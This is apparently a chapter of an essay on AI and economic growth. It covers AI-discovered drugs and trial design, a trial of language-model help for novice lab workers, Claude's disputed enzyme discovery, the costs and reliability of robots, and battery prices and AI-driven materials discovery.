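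The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Existing drugs usually only slow the decline, so an improvement would be a major advance, but each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years. The phase III trial should provide much better evidence. The plan is to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

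### Shorter trials or fewer failures

AI could also shorten the trials. Software can search hospital records for eligible patients, identify hospitals that are likely to recruit quickly, and draft the documents that regulators require. In rentosertib's phase III trial, each patient needs a year of treatment because the main outcome is the yearly decline in lung capacity. Recruitment, analysis and regulatory review take up the other two to three years before approval, and AI might speed up all of these.

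Better selection of patients could also make trials smaller, although these savings have not been measured. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect. If AI could identify patients in whom a drug worked twice as well, a trial that now needs 320 patients could in principle need only 80. But a smaller trial would be less likely to reveal rare side effects, and regulators might approve the drug only for the kind of patient who took part.

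In the ten-year example, once AI has cut discovery to 0.4 years, speeding it up further can save at most another 0.4 years, while halving the six years of trials would save three years.

Unlike faster discovery, a higher success rate changes how many drugs reach the market as well as when they arrive. Suppose companies put 100 new drugs into phase I every year. At a success rate of 8.1 percent, about eight eventually reach the market. If discovery becomes ten times as fast, those drugs arrive 3.6 years earlier, but the same number of trials still produces about eight drugs a year. Doubling the success rate raises that to about 16 and reduces the number of failures per approved drug from about 11 to about 5.

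Faster and cheaper discovery could let companies put more drugs into trials, which would raise the number of approvals. But each additional trial needs money, doctors and patients, and most of the additional drugs would fail if today's failure rates held.

Phase II offers the most room for improvement. If AI drugs really succeed 40 percent of the time in phase II, compared with 29 percent for the industry, and do no better at other stages, the overall success rate rises from 8.1 to 11.2 percent. If perfect choice of targets let every drug pass phase II, the overall rate would rise to about 28 percent. Better predictions of how human biology responds to a drug would therefore help medicine more than further speeding up chemistry.

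### Help at the laboratory bench

Much of biology also depends on practical skill, such as keeping cells alive or noticing that a sample has gone wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of this skill. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

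The participants worked on five tasks in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without human guidance. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Hong and colleagues were testing whether AI makes dangerous biology easier, but ordinary research relies on many of the same skills.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. At growing cells, 69 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also got further on most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced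 success.

The language models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Its mid-2025 models are now well out of date, and experienced scientists might gain more than novices because they can recognise bad advice. Still, the models had scored well on written biology tests, and in this trial those scores were a poor guide to how much the models helped in the lab.

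### The September 2026 enzyme discovery

AI has a clearer advantage when the work is searching data. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses that attack bacteria. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes over 21 hours and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

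One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for one of the enzymes. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted into the best-known gene-editing tools. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic bases its claim of novelty on the repeats and an accompanying second protein.

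Anthropic and a researcher from the University of Copenhagen disagree about how original the finding was. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic, reports from records of the session that Claude spotted the repeats by examining the DNA directly. It traces this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

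Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed his doctorate at Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. He had entered drafts and analyses into his private Claude account, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports him as saying that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and says he could not prove it. He suggests that his material may have entered the model's training data, but thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

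The session records support Anthropic's account of how Claude found the pattern during the search, but they do not show what the model had already learned in training or how much the scientists' own knowledge influenced their instructions. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Scripps News reports that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

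Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it could edit genes, and finding out will require slow laboratory experiments. Scientists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023. An AI that spotted the repeats in a day would have shortened those 36 years very little. The larger benefit may come from AI agents' ability to check far more oddities than people can, which gives laboratories more leads to follow.

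### From better medicine to measured output

New medicines add to output directly when companies make and sell them. If medicines account for 2 percent of output and AI doubles their real value over ten years, this adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth during that decade. A drug can also reduce health spending if a single course of treatment replaces years of hospital care, which frees doctors and hospital beds for other patients.

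Healthier people can also work for longer. In the growth accounting above, with α at 0.4, one percent more labour raises output by 0.6 percent. If better health extended a 40-year working life by two years, the workforce would grow by about 5 percent and output by about 3 percent. Spread over 20 years, that would add 0.15 points to annual growth. Output could eventually rise by closer to 5 percent as firms bought equipment for the extra workers, but the growth rate would still not rise permanently. Longer working lives and the added drug sales would together add about 0.35 points a year, a small part of the four extra points that very high growth would require.

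The gain from longer working lives depends on people retiring later. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis mostly affects people over 60, so a successful drug for it would probably add more years of retirement than of work. Output statistics largely exclude the value of those years to the people who live them. Suppose a drug costs $5,000 per patient and gives 100,000 retired people one more healthy year, which each of them values at $100,000. The benefit to patients is $10 billion, but the drug's sales add only $500 million to measured output.

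## Robotics: from AI models to cheap physical labour

Better medicines add to the workforce slowly, by keeping people healthy for longer, but robots could add to it directly if an hour of their work costs less than an hour of a person's. Today's industrial robots mostly repeat identical tasks, such as welding the same car body. An engineer programs the arm to move through a fixed series of positions, and factory staff set up the line so that every part arrives in the same place. If the product changes, the engineer has to reprogram the arm. AI could remove much of this preparation and let robots work where objects and surroundings vary.

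### From fixed programs to learned movements

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and produces commands for the robot's motors. Developers start with a model that has already learned from the internet how images relate to text, then train it on records of robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works from the past four years. According to the review, researchers previously trained a separate control program for each robot, task and setting.

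*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from the company Physical Intelligence. On most of the company's robots, the model predicts one second of movement as 50 steps. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model predicts again from new camera images. If an object slips, the robot can therefore adjust two or three times a second, which a fixed program can't do.

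Most of the training data comes from demonstrations in which a person controls the robot remotely. The model learns to reproduce the movements, so nobody has to write out positions and rules for every task. But a model that sees only good demonstrations learns little about recovering from mistakes, so Physical Intelligence also trains on failed attempts and labels each one for speed, quality and errors. Operators then instruct the working robot to make a fast, high-quality attempt with no errors. Kadam and Parsa report that an earlier Physical Intelligence model also learned from its own attempts at jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso. On the hardest of these, it more than doubled its output per hour and roughly halved its failure rate.

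Simulation replaces some of the trial and error on physical equipment. A simulated robot can fall over without breaking, and thousands of copies can train at once. One recent model, Qwen-VLA, was trained on 7.2 million simulated movement sequences. Simulation works less well for cloth, cables and anything else whose behaviour is hard to calculate.

Some general-purpose AI models control robots without producing movements directly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon plans a task, then writes and runs ordinary control code, which automates conventional robot programming. *RoboHarness* (2026) claims that general models in a simple software framework outperform specialised robot models, and includes results for 100 everyday objects.

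AI can also help design the robots. Software can generate thousands of gripper shapes, test them in simulation and select the best for engineers to build. This reduces the number of prototypes needed, but engineers still have to run a real gripper for thousands of hours to find out which parts wear out.

### The shortage of robot data

Robot developers have far less training data than language model developers. Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of remotely controlled movement. Xiaomi claimed more than 100,000 hours in the title of a July 2026 paper, which *XPolicyLab* (2026) cites. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 million hours to read 10 trillion words, a plausible amount of training text for a language model. By this rough measure, the language model has almost 7,000 times as much data as Xiaomi claimed.

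An hour of robot movement teaches a model different things from an hour of reading, and more hours are not always better. In tests on RT-1, an early robot model, variety in the data mattered more than quantity. Robots at work could also close the data gap quickly. If 100,000 robots each recorded 4,000 hours a year, they would produce 400 million hours of data a year, although much of it would be repetitive.

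### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

Many models now score about 98 percent on LIBERO, the most widely used simulated test of robot skills. These scores are weak evidence of how a robot would perform in a new setting. Kadam and Parsa describe a follow-up test that moved the objects slightly from their training positions. OpenVLA and π0, which had both scored above 90 percent, fell to zero. In another test, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting pose cut the success rate from about 95 percent to under 30 percent.

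AI models can also fail at harder versions of a familiar task. *RoboSPA* (2026) tested the X-VLA model at five levels of difficulty. Its success rate at stacking blocks in a given colour order fell from 91 percent at the easiest level to 1 percent at the hardest, while its rate for putting bottles in a bin fell only from 95 to 61 percent. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recorded 56,700 attempts by AI systems across all its tasks. Eight of the tasks, including carrying a tray of loose balls and cooking at a controlled temperature, had no successful attempts. Pre-written movement scripts completed all eight, so the simulated robots were physically capable of the work.

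AI models control real robots more successfully when the test closely resembles their training. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model had a success rate of 92.5 percent on short, familiar tasks with one arm and 72 percent on tasks that needed two arms. *LM-X* (2026) reports average success rates of 85 and 80 percent on two robots that were rare or absent in the model's earlier training, but only after further training on the specific tasks. Both papers report only 10 or 20 trials per task.

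*World Action Planner* (2026) compared three approaches on a real robot, using new tasks without demonstrations. A model trained to produce movements never succeeded, and a general model that planned the steps succeeded 10 percent of the time. Adding a "world model", which predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action, raised the success rate to between 60 and 70 percent.

The strongest evidence of general skill comes from the developer of π0.7. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and it followed instructions much better than the company's earlier models. It also folded shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data. It got about as far through the task as experienced remote operators trying it on that robot for the first time, which is a lower standard than a person folding shirts by hand. The paper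 measures speed in successes per hour relative to earlier robot models, so it doesn't show how far robots remain behind people.

Laboratories usually report success per attempt, but a business also needs to know how long a robot can work before someone has to step in. At 60 tasks an hour, a robot with a 90 percent success rate fails every ten minutes on average. At 99 percent, it fails every 100 minutes. To average one failure in an eight-hour shift, it needs a success rate of 99.8 percent. None of the real-robot results above comes close to that.

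### Robots sold and robots at work

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 of them and the United States about 38,500. Five million robots now operate in factories, more than double the number seven years earlier. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7 percent a year, so it does not expect AI to cause a sudden boom.

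Sales of mobile robots are growing faster, from a smaller base. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, up 21 percent. This figure covers 238 service robot suppliers, so the true total is probably higher.

The same release puts sales of full-size humanoid robots at about 7,000 in 2025. Many were not doing productive work. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that many went to research institutions and to companies that wanted to generate training data. Carmakers were testing at most a few dozen robots in their plants.

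Other organisations use broader definitions and report higher numbers. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts shipments in 2025 at 14,400 from Chinese manufacturers alone. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Most of the recent growth came from robots that guide or entertain visitors in theme parks, shops and reception areas. Use in factories and warehouses was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

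Forecasts for humanoid shipments in 2026 range from just over 50,000 (Counterpoint) to 90,000 (Bank of America). To reach 90,000, manufacturers would have to ship about 52,000 in the fourth quarter, more than three times the third-quarter total of 16,000. For 2030, Bank of America expects 1.2 million and the research firm Smart Analytics Global expects half a million, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

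Company plans are more ambitious. Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid in California in October 2026, and ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports a target of 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027. According to iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides*, Tesla has not said how many it makes now and expects to deliver the first robots to customers in late 2027. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has suggested a price of around $20,000, but Tesla has not confirmed it.

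AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of almost $300 million. The average price was therefore roughly $31,000 per robot, or less if some of the revenue came from other products and services.

### The cost of a robot hour

To compare a robot with a worker, a business needs the cost of the amount of work that a person does in an hour:

cost = (P/T + M + E + S/N) / v

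P is the purchase price and T is the number of hours the robot works before it wears out. M and E are the hourly costs of maintenance and electricity. S is the hourly cost of a supervisor, N is the number of robots each supervisor looks after, and v is the robot's speed relative to a person's.

This example uses a humanoid that costs $30,000, close to AgiBot's average revenue per robot. The other inputs are assumptions, because humanoids haven't been in use long enough to provide them. The robot works 4,000 hours a year for three years, so its purchase price comes to $2.50 an hour. Maintenance adds $1.20 an hour and electricity $0.10. One supervisor looks after five robots, and each robot works at half the speed of a person. A supervisor costs $40 an hour in a rich country and $5 in a poor one, while an ordinary worker costs $30 and $3.

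| Change to the example | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| None | $23.60 | $9.60 |
| Maintenance costs half as much | $22.40 | $8.40 |
| Price halves, or the robot lasts twice as many hours | $21.10 | $7.10 |
| One supervisor looks after ten robots | $15.60 | $8.60 |
| The robot works as fast as a person | $11.80 | $4.80 |
| All of these | $5.95 | $2.45 |
| Cost of a worker | $30 | $3 |

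In this example, the robot is already cheaper than the worker in the rich country, but only if it can do the whole job. Cheaper hardware makes little difference there, because using the robot would cost $18.60 even if the robot itself were free. In the poor country, the purchase is the largest cost. Of the changes in the table, three are needed together to make the robot cheaper than the worker there: a lower price or longer life, cheaper maintenance, and the speed of a person. Even then, the robot costs $2.95 to the worker's $3 if one supervisor still looks after five robots.

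In a rich country, a robot's reliability matters more than its speed or price. A faster robot makes more mistakes an hour if its failure rate stays the same. Suppose a robot attempts 30 tasks an hour at half speed, fails at 10 percent of them, and needs four minutes of a supervisor's time after each failure. It then takes up 12 minutes of the supervisor's time every hour, so one supervisor can look after only five robots. At full speed with the same failure rate, a supervisor could manage two or three, and the cost in the rich country would fall only to $19.80. If the robot stayed at half speed but succeeded 99 percent of the time, one supervisor could manage 50 and the cost would fall to $9.20.

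Remote control is another way to deal with poor reliability. A robot with no autonomy, working in the rich country under a full-time operator in the poor one, would cost $17.60, still less than a local worker. The International Federation of Robotics notes that current humanoids often need remote operators.

Simpler robots are cheaper to own because they last longer. If an industrial arm costs $100,000 with installation and works for 60,000 hours, the purchase comes to $1.67 an hour. For a $25,000 warehouse robot that lasts 25,000 hours, it comes to $1 an hour. These prices and lifetimes are also assumptions, but they help explain why businesses buy so many more arms and wheeled robots than humanoids.

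### What earlier robots did for productivity

In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that industrial robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour worked, similar to steam's peak contribution in Britain. They also found that robots raised total factor productivity.

That estimate looks high compared with the value of the robots. If today's 5 million robots cost $100,000 each, the stock is worth $500 billion. If it earns its owners 20 percent a year, that is $100 billion, or less than 0.1 percent of world output. In the growth accounting above, a 9 percent increase in the stock would then add less than 0.01 percentage points to growth. Robots may have brought factories gains well beyond their cost, for example through better quality and less waste. But the industries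 that bought the most robots may also have been modernising in other ways, which would make the 0.36 points an overestimate.

Humanoids would need enormous numbers to affect world growth. A humanoid working at half human speed for 4,000 hours a year does about as much as one full-time worker. A million of them would add 0.03 percent to a world workforce of about 3.6 billion and raise output by about 0.02 percent. Tesla also plans a factory in Texas with a capacity of 10 million a year. If both factories ran at full capacity, they would add almost 0.2 percentage points to growth in their first year, and less later as more of their production went to replacing worn-out robots. Adding four points would take far more factories, which is one reason some economists consider robots that build robots.

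### How quickly robots could improve

The case for rapid progress rests on general models and data. A single π0.7 model matches earlier models that Physical Intelligence trained separately for espresso making, box building and laundry, so a gain in the general model can improve many skills at once. Robots already in use can supply more data, and customers can install a better model without buying new hardware. A business can start with tasks where failures have minor consequences. Musk expects to use Optimus first for dangerous and repetitive industrial work.

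Hardware will probably improve more slowly. Tesla has not finished designing Optimus's hands. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that Musk hopes to solve the remaining problems with design, reliability and working life by the end of 2027, and that limited supplies of rare-earth magnets from China are also a problem. Computing alone cannot show in a week that a hand will last three years, although engineers can speed up some wear tests.

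Safety approval also requires many hours of testing on real robots. Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours without such a failure, which would take nine months with 100 robots each running 4,000 hours a year. If the regulator required a new test after every major change to the AI model, the robots in use would always run older software than the best available. Fences and speed limits reduce the need for such proof, so robots are likely to spread through factories and warehouses well before they work unsupervised in homes and hospitals.

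## Energy storage and materials: discovery, manufacturing and cost decline

Mobile robots and electric cars run on lithium-ion batteries, and electricity grids use them to store solar power for the evening, so cheaper batteries would help several other technologies. Manufacturers and analysts have tracked battery prices for more than three decades, which makes it possible to work out how much AI would have to speed up the fall in prices for its effect to be visible in the data.

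### Battery prices since 1991

Lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991. Over the next three decades, their price per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage fell by about 97 percent after inflation, according to *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021). The research firm BloombergNEF surveys the price of complete packs, which combine cells with casing and electronics. *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (Energy-Storage.news, 2025) reports the survey results up to 2025, and *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (Kothari, 2026) reports the latest result.

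| Survey year | Average pack price per kWh |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $139 |
| 2024 | $115 |
| 2025 | $108 |
| 2026 | $117 |

Lithium-ion battery pack prices rose 5 percent in 2026, to $117 per kilowatt-hour from a 2025 price that the newer survey restates as $111 (EconoTimes, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, 2026). This was only the second rise since the survey began in 2010. Packs still cost 92 percent less in real terms than in 2010, which implies a 2010 price of roughly $1,500 and an average fall of about 15 percent a year.

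BloombergNEF attributes the 2026 rise in battery prices to strong demand for grid storage, American tariffs and new Chinese taxes, among other causes. It expects prices to fall again in 2027 as metal prices rise more slowly and more buyers choose cheaper chemistries, according to TGRT Haber's *Batarya fiyatlarında dört yıl sonra bir ilk! Düşüş dönemi sona erdi* (2026).

### The learning curve

For many manufactured goods, cost falls by a similar percentage each time cumulative production, the total amount ever made, doubles. Economists call this relation the learning curve:

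C = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−b)

The cost per unit is C = C₀(X/X₀)^(−b), where X is cumulative production, C₀ and X₀ are the starting values, and b determines how quickly cost falls. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the fraction by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. With a learning rate of 20 percent, b is about 0.32, and a battery that costs $100 today would cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three.

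How long this takes depends on how fast production grows. Demand for electric vehicle batteries rose by nearly 30 percent in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in Wissen Research's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Set for Strong Growth* (2026). If cumulative production grew by 30 percent a year, it would double every 2.6 years. Three doublings would take about eight years, and the cost would fall by about 8 percent a year.

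The learning curve is a correlation, so it doesn't show that production itself makes batteries cheaper. Cheaper batteries also attract more buyers, which increases production, and research continues while factories expand. Ziegler and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They wrote an equation for the cost of a standard cylindrical cell, with variables such as the charge it holds, the price of each material and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much each variable contributed as the cost fell from about $810 per kWh in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s.

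| Cause | Share of the fall | Approximate saving per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 54 percent | $324 |
| Larger factories and bulk purchasing | Nearly 30 percent | $180 |
| Other causes, including metal prices | 14 percent | $84 |
| Improvements from routine production | 2 percent | $12 |

Advances in chemistry and materials science account for about half of the total fall in battery costs. For example, the charge held by a cell of the same size rose from 1.7 to 3.1 amp-hours, so each kWh of storage needed fewer casings and less factory time.

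These shares involve some judgement. Ziegler and colleagues could not establish why electrode materials became cheaper, so they divided most of that saving equally between research, scale and other causes. Research remained the largest cause in nearly all the other divisions they tried.

Their data also end in 2015, and research may matter less now. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the 2025 price drop to excess factory capacity, intense competition and a shift to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper material that chemists have known about for decades.

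AI could reduce battery prices by improving research or by increasing production. So far, most of the work has gone into research on new materials.

### Screening and simulating materials

Battery chemists look for compounds that store or conduct lithium and don't break down in use. They can estimate a compound's energy with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical calculation, but this is too slow for screening many millions of compounds. AI models trained on the results of earlier calculations can estimate the energy much faster.

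Google DeepMind's GNoME generates candidate crystals, estimates their energies with neural networks, checks promising ones with density functional theory, and trains on the results before the next round, according to *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025). It predicted 2.2 million crystals. The survey calls all of them stable, but Kedar Hippalgaonkar, writing in *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), counts only about 380,000 as theoretically stable. He adds that making just one can take months of experiments.

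Many of GNoME's crystals are also unlike what chemists usually make. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 of them with 81,531 chemical formulas in the experimental record since 1980. Only 3.6 percent used a set of elements that appears in any of those formulas, although 76.8 percent combined their elements in familiar ratios. Chemists may have overlooked these combinations, or they may have had good reasons to avoid them. DeepMind selected the 5,000 crystals for publication, so they may not be typical of the rest.

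Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with specified properties, such as stiffness. Its best-known success is TaCr2O6, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025) reports that chemists made the compound and found its resistance to compression to be within 20 percent of the predicted value. However, Juelsholt (2025) points out in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that tantalum and chromium share the same positions at random in the real material, while MatterGen had predicted separate positions for them. He argues that prediction tools often mistake known materials with this kind of disorder for new, ordered ones.

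AI can also simulate how atoms move, which helps chemists estimate how easily lithium passes through a material. If a simulation needed a million steps and density functional theory took one minute for each, it would take almost two years. A learned model that takes a hundredth of a second per step would finish in under three hours. Researchers also use such models to discard unstable candidate materials, and *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* tests one, CHGNet, for this purpose. The models' estimates become less reliable for arrangements of atoms unlike those in the training data, which is a problem when searching for new materials.

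### The dispute over the A-Lab

Automated laboratories could reduce the time it takes to make and check these candidates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Software suggests a recipe based on published ones, and robots mix and heat the powders. An X-ray instrument then records a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. If the pattern indicates that the target compound hasn't formed, the software changes the recipe and the robots try again.

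Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. With some human help, the total rose to 43. Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were probably known materials with disordered atoms, the same problem that Juelsholt later found with TaCr2O6. Ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software often identified the wrong one.

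Szymanski and colleagues have since acknowledged the concerns in an *Author Correction* in *Nature*. According to a summary by Briefly, they checked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while four remained inconclusive. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now refers to "inorganic materials".

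If the corrected count is right, the A-Lab made about two of its target compounds a day. That is still fast, since making a predicted material often takes months or even years, according to a talk on the A-Lab at the MACH Conference. But if the compounds were already known, they were probably easier to make than new ones, because chemists had published recipes for them or for close relatives. The A-Lab's speed on these targets is therefore weak evidence of how quickly it could make a new material. There is little evidence from industry either, and MIT has disowned the best-known study of AI in a company's materials laboratory.

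### From a promising material to a factory

AI-designed materials are starting to be tested in working battery cells. In 2026, a team at the University of Chicago used AI to design complete electrolytes, the liquid mixtures that carry lithium between a battery's electrodes. The system chose the ingredients and their proportions to meet targets for properties such as conductivity and viscosity. Several of its mixtures performed as well as the best existing electrolytes in lithium-metal cells, but none beat them, according to the university's *“ElectrolyteGPT” can generate new formulations for battery development*. A manufacturer would have little reason to switch to a mixture that only matched existing ones, unless it were cheaper or safer.

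A better material can take decades to reach a large market. Researchers at the University of Texas reported in 1997 that lithium iron phosphate could serve as a battery electrode. Manufacturers were selling it in power-tool batteries by about 2006, and in 2025 it accounted for more than 55 percent of electric vehicle battery capacity, according to Wissen Research. Solid-state batteries, which replace the liquid electrolyte with a solid, have taken even longer. *Solid-state batteries have been just around the corner for decades* (Pasternack, 2026) describes them as only now leaving the laboratory.

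The following example shows which steps AI might shorten for a new material that takes ten years to go from prediction to mass production. The times are illustrative assumptions.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Screening and simulation | 6 months | A few days |
| Making the material | 18 months | 9 months |
| Testing small cells | 24 months | 6 months |
| Pilot production and customer tests | 36 months | 36 months |
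| Building and starting the factory | 36 months | 36 months |
| Total | 10 years | About 7¼ years |

Faster screening alone saves only six months. AI could save more time in testing, because it may be able to predict a cell's lifetime from its early behaviour. If a cell has to last 3,000 charging cycles and each takes four hours, a full test takes 500 days, while the first 100 cycles take 17 days. But a model trained on older chemistries may miss a new way of failing, so manufacturers will still want full tests before they offer a long warranty.

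AI can also help once a factory is running, by adjusting machines and spotting defects early. If a factory discards 10 percent of its cells and AI halves that, the cost of each good cell falls by about 5 percent. With a 20 percent learning rate, about a quarter of a doubling in cumulative production would reduce cost by the same amount. The saving is also a level effect, because a factory can't save more than it now wastes.

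Better forecasts of prices and demand can help the operator of a grid battery decide when to charge it and when to sell. BloombergNEF estimates that electricity from a new four-hour battery project cost $78 per megawatt-hour in 2025, averaged over the project's life, according to Energy Connects' *Costs of Big Batteries Are Tumbling and Can Boost Clean Power*. If better scheduling let the battery deliver 10 percent more energy without wearing out sooner, the cost would fall to about $71. That reduction is about a third of the drop to $58 that BloombergNEF expects by 2035.

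### How much AI would have to add

Suppose that prices would fall by 8 percent a year without a boost from AI, as in the learning-curve example, and that chemistry and materials research still accounts for half of the fall. The table shows what would happen if AI made that research more productive and nothing else changed.

| Pace of materials research (today = 1) | Annual fall in price | Pack price after ten years |
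|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 percent | $50 |
| 1.5 | 10 percent | $41 |
| 2 | 11.9 percent | $33 |

AI's effect on battery prices would take years to notice. Bloomberg's *Why global battery prices are expected to drop again in 2026* (2025) reported BloombergNEF's December 2025 forecast of a $105 price in 2026, which was about a tenth too low. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast, it would take about five years for the actual price to differ from the price without AI by as much as that forecasting error. New materials would also have to reach factories before the two prices began to differ.

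Trade policy has a larger and more immediate effect. Packs cost $145 per kWh in North America in 2026 and $88 in China, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Closing that gap would save North American buyers 39 percent, about as much as two doublings of production would.

The direct effect on world growth would be small even if AI did much better. Wissen Research values the lithium-ion market at $209 billion in 2026, less than 0.2 percent of world output. Halving the cost of today's batteries over ten years would add about 0.01 percentage points a year to growth, or about 0.1 points with ten times as many batteries. Larger gains would have to come from what cheap storage makes possible, such as solar power at night.

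### Data centres as customers

AI also needs large amounts of electricity, and data centres now buy batteries to help secure it. Kothari lists data centres among the sources of the storage demand that pushed up battery prices in 2026. The average price of packs for stationary storage rose by 23 percent, to $89 per kWh, compared with 2 percent for electric car packs. Semafor's *Battery storage prices drop to record low, report finds* (2026) reports that data centres' demand for power has also helped push the cost of American gas turbines, an alternative to batteries, to a record high.

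Planned North American capacity for storage batteries now exceeds 250 gigawatt-hours a year, according to SEIA's *Energy Storage Market Outlook Q3 2026* (2026). LG Energy Solution and Honda built a factory in Ohio to make electric car batteries, but it is making cells for stationary storage instead. Panasonic has opened a research centre in Osaka to develop batteries for cars and data centres, according to *Panasonic Energy launches new global battery R&D hub in Japan*.

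This demand should eventually make batteries cheaper if production itself lowers costs. With a 20 percent learning rate, a 10 percent increase in cumulative production cuts costs by about 3 percent. The benefit is smaller if factories switch from car batteries to storage, since total production then rises less. Other buyers, especially solar and wind developers, account for much of the growth in storage, so AI causes only part of the price rise and factory expansion.

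So far, AI has affected storage more through its demand for electricity than through research. That demand is already affecting prices and factory plans, while the materials AI has helped to find have yet to make batteries measurably cheaper. Pack prices have fallen by less than 6 percent a year since 2023, well below the average annual decline since 2010. A material that AI identified in 2023 would probably still be in testing, so the slower decline doesn't show that AI research has failed.

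## Machines that produce machines: growth from capital that replaces labour

In the examples so far, better medicines, robots and batteries each add at most a few tenths of a percentage point a year to growth. Much larger effects are possible if machines can do all the work needed to build more machines. An economy could then grow through saving and investment alone, however few people it had.

### Why extra machines normally add less and less

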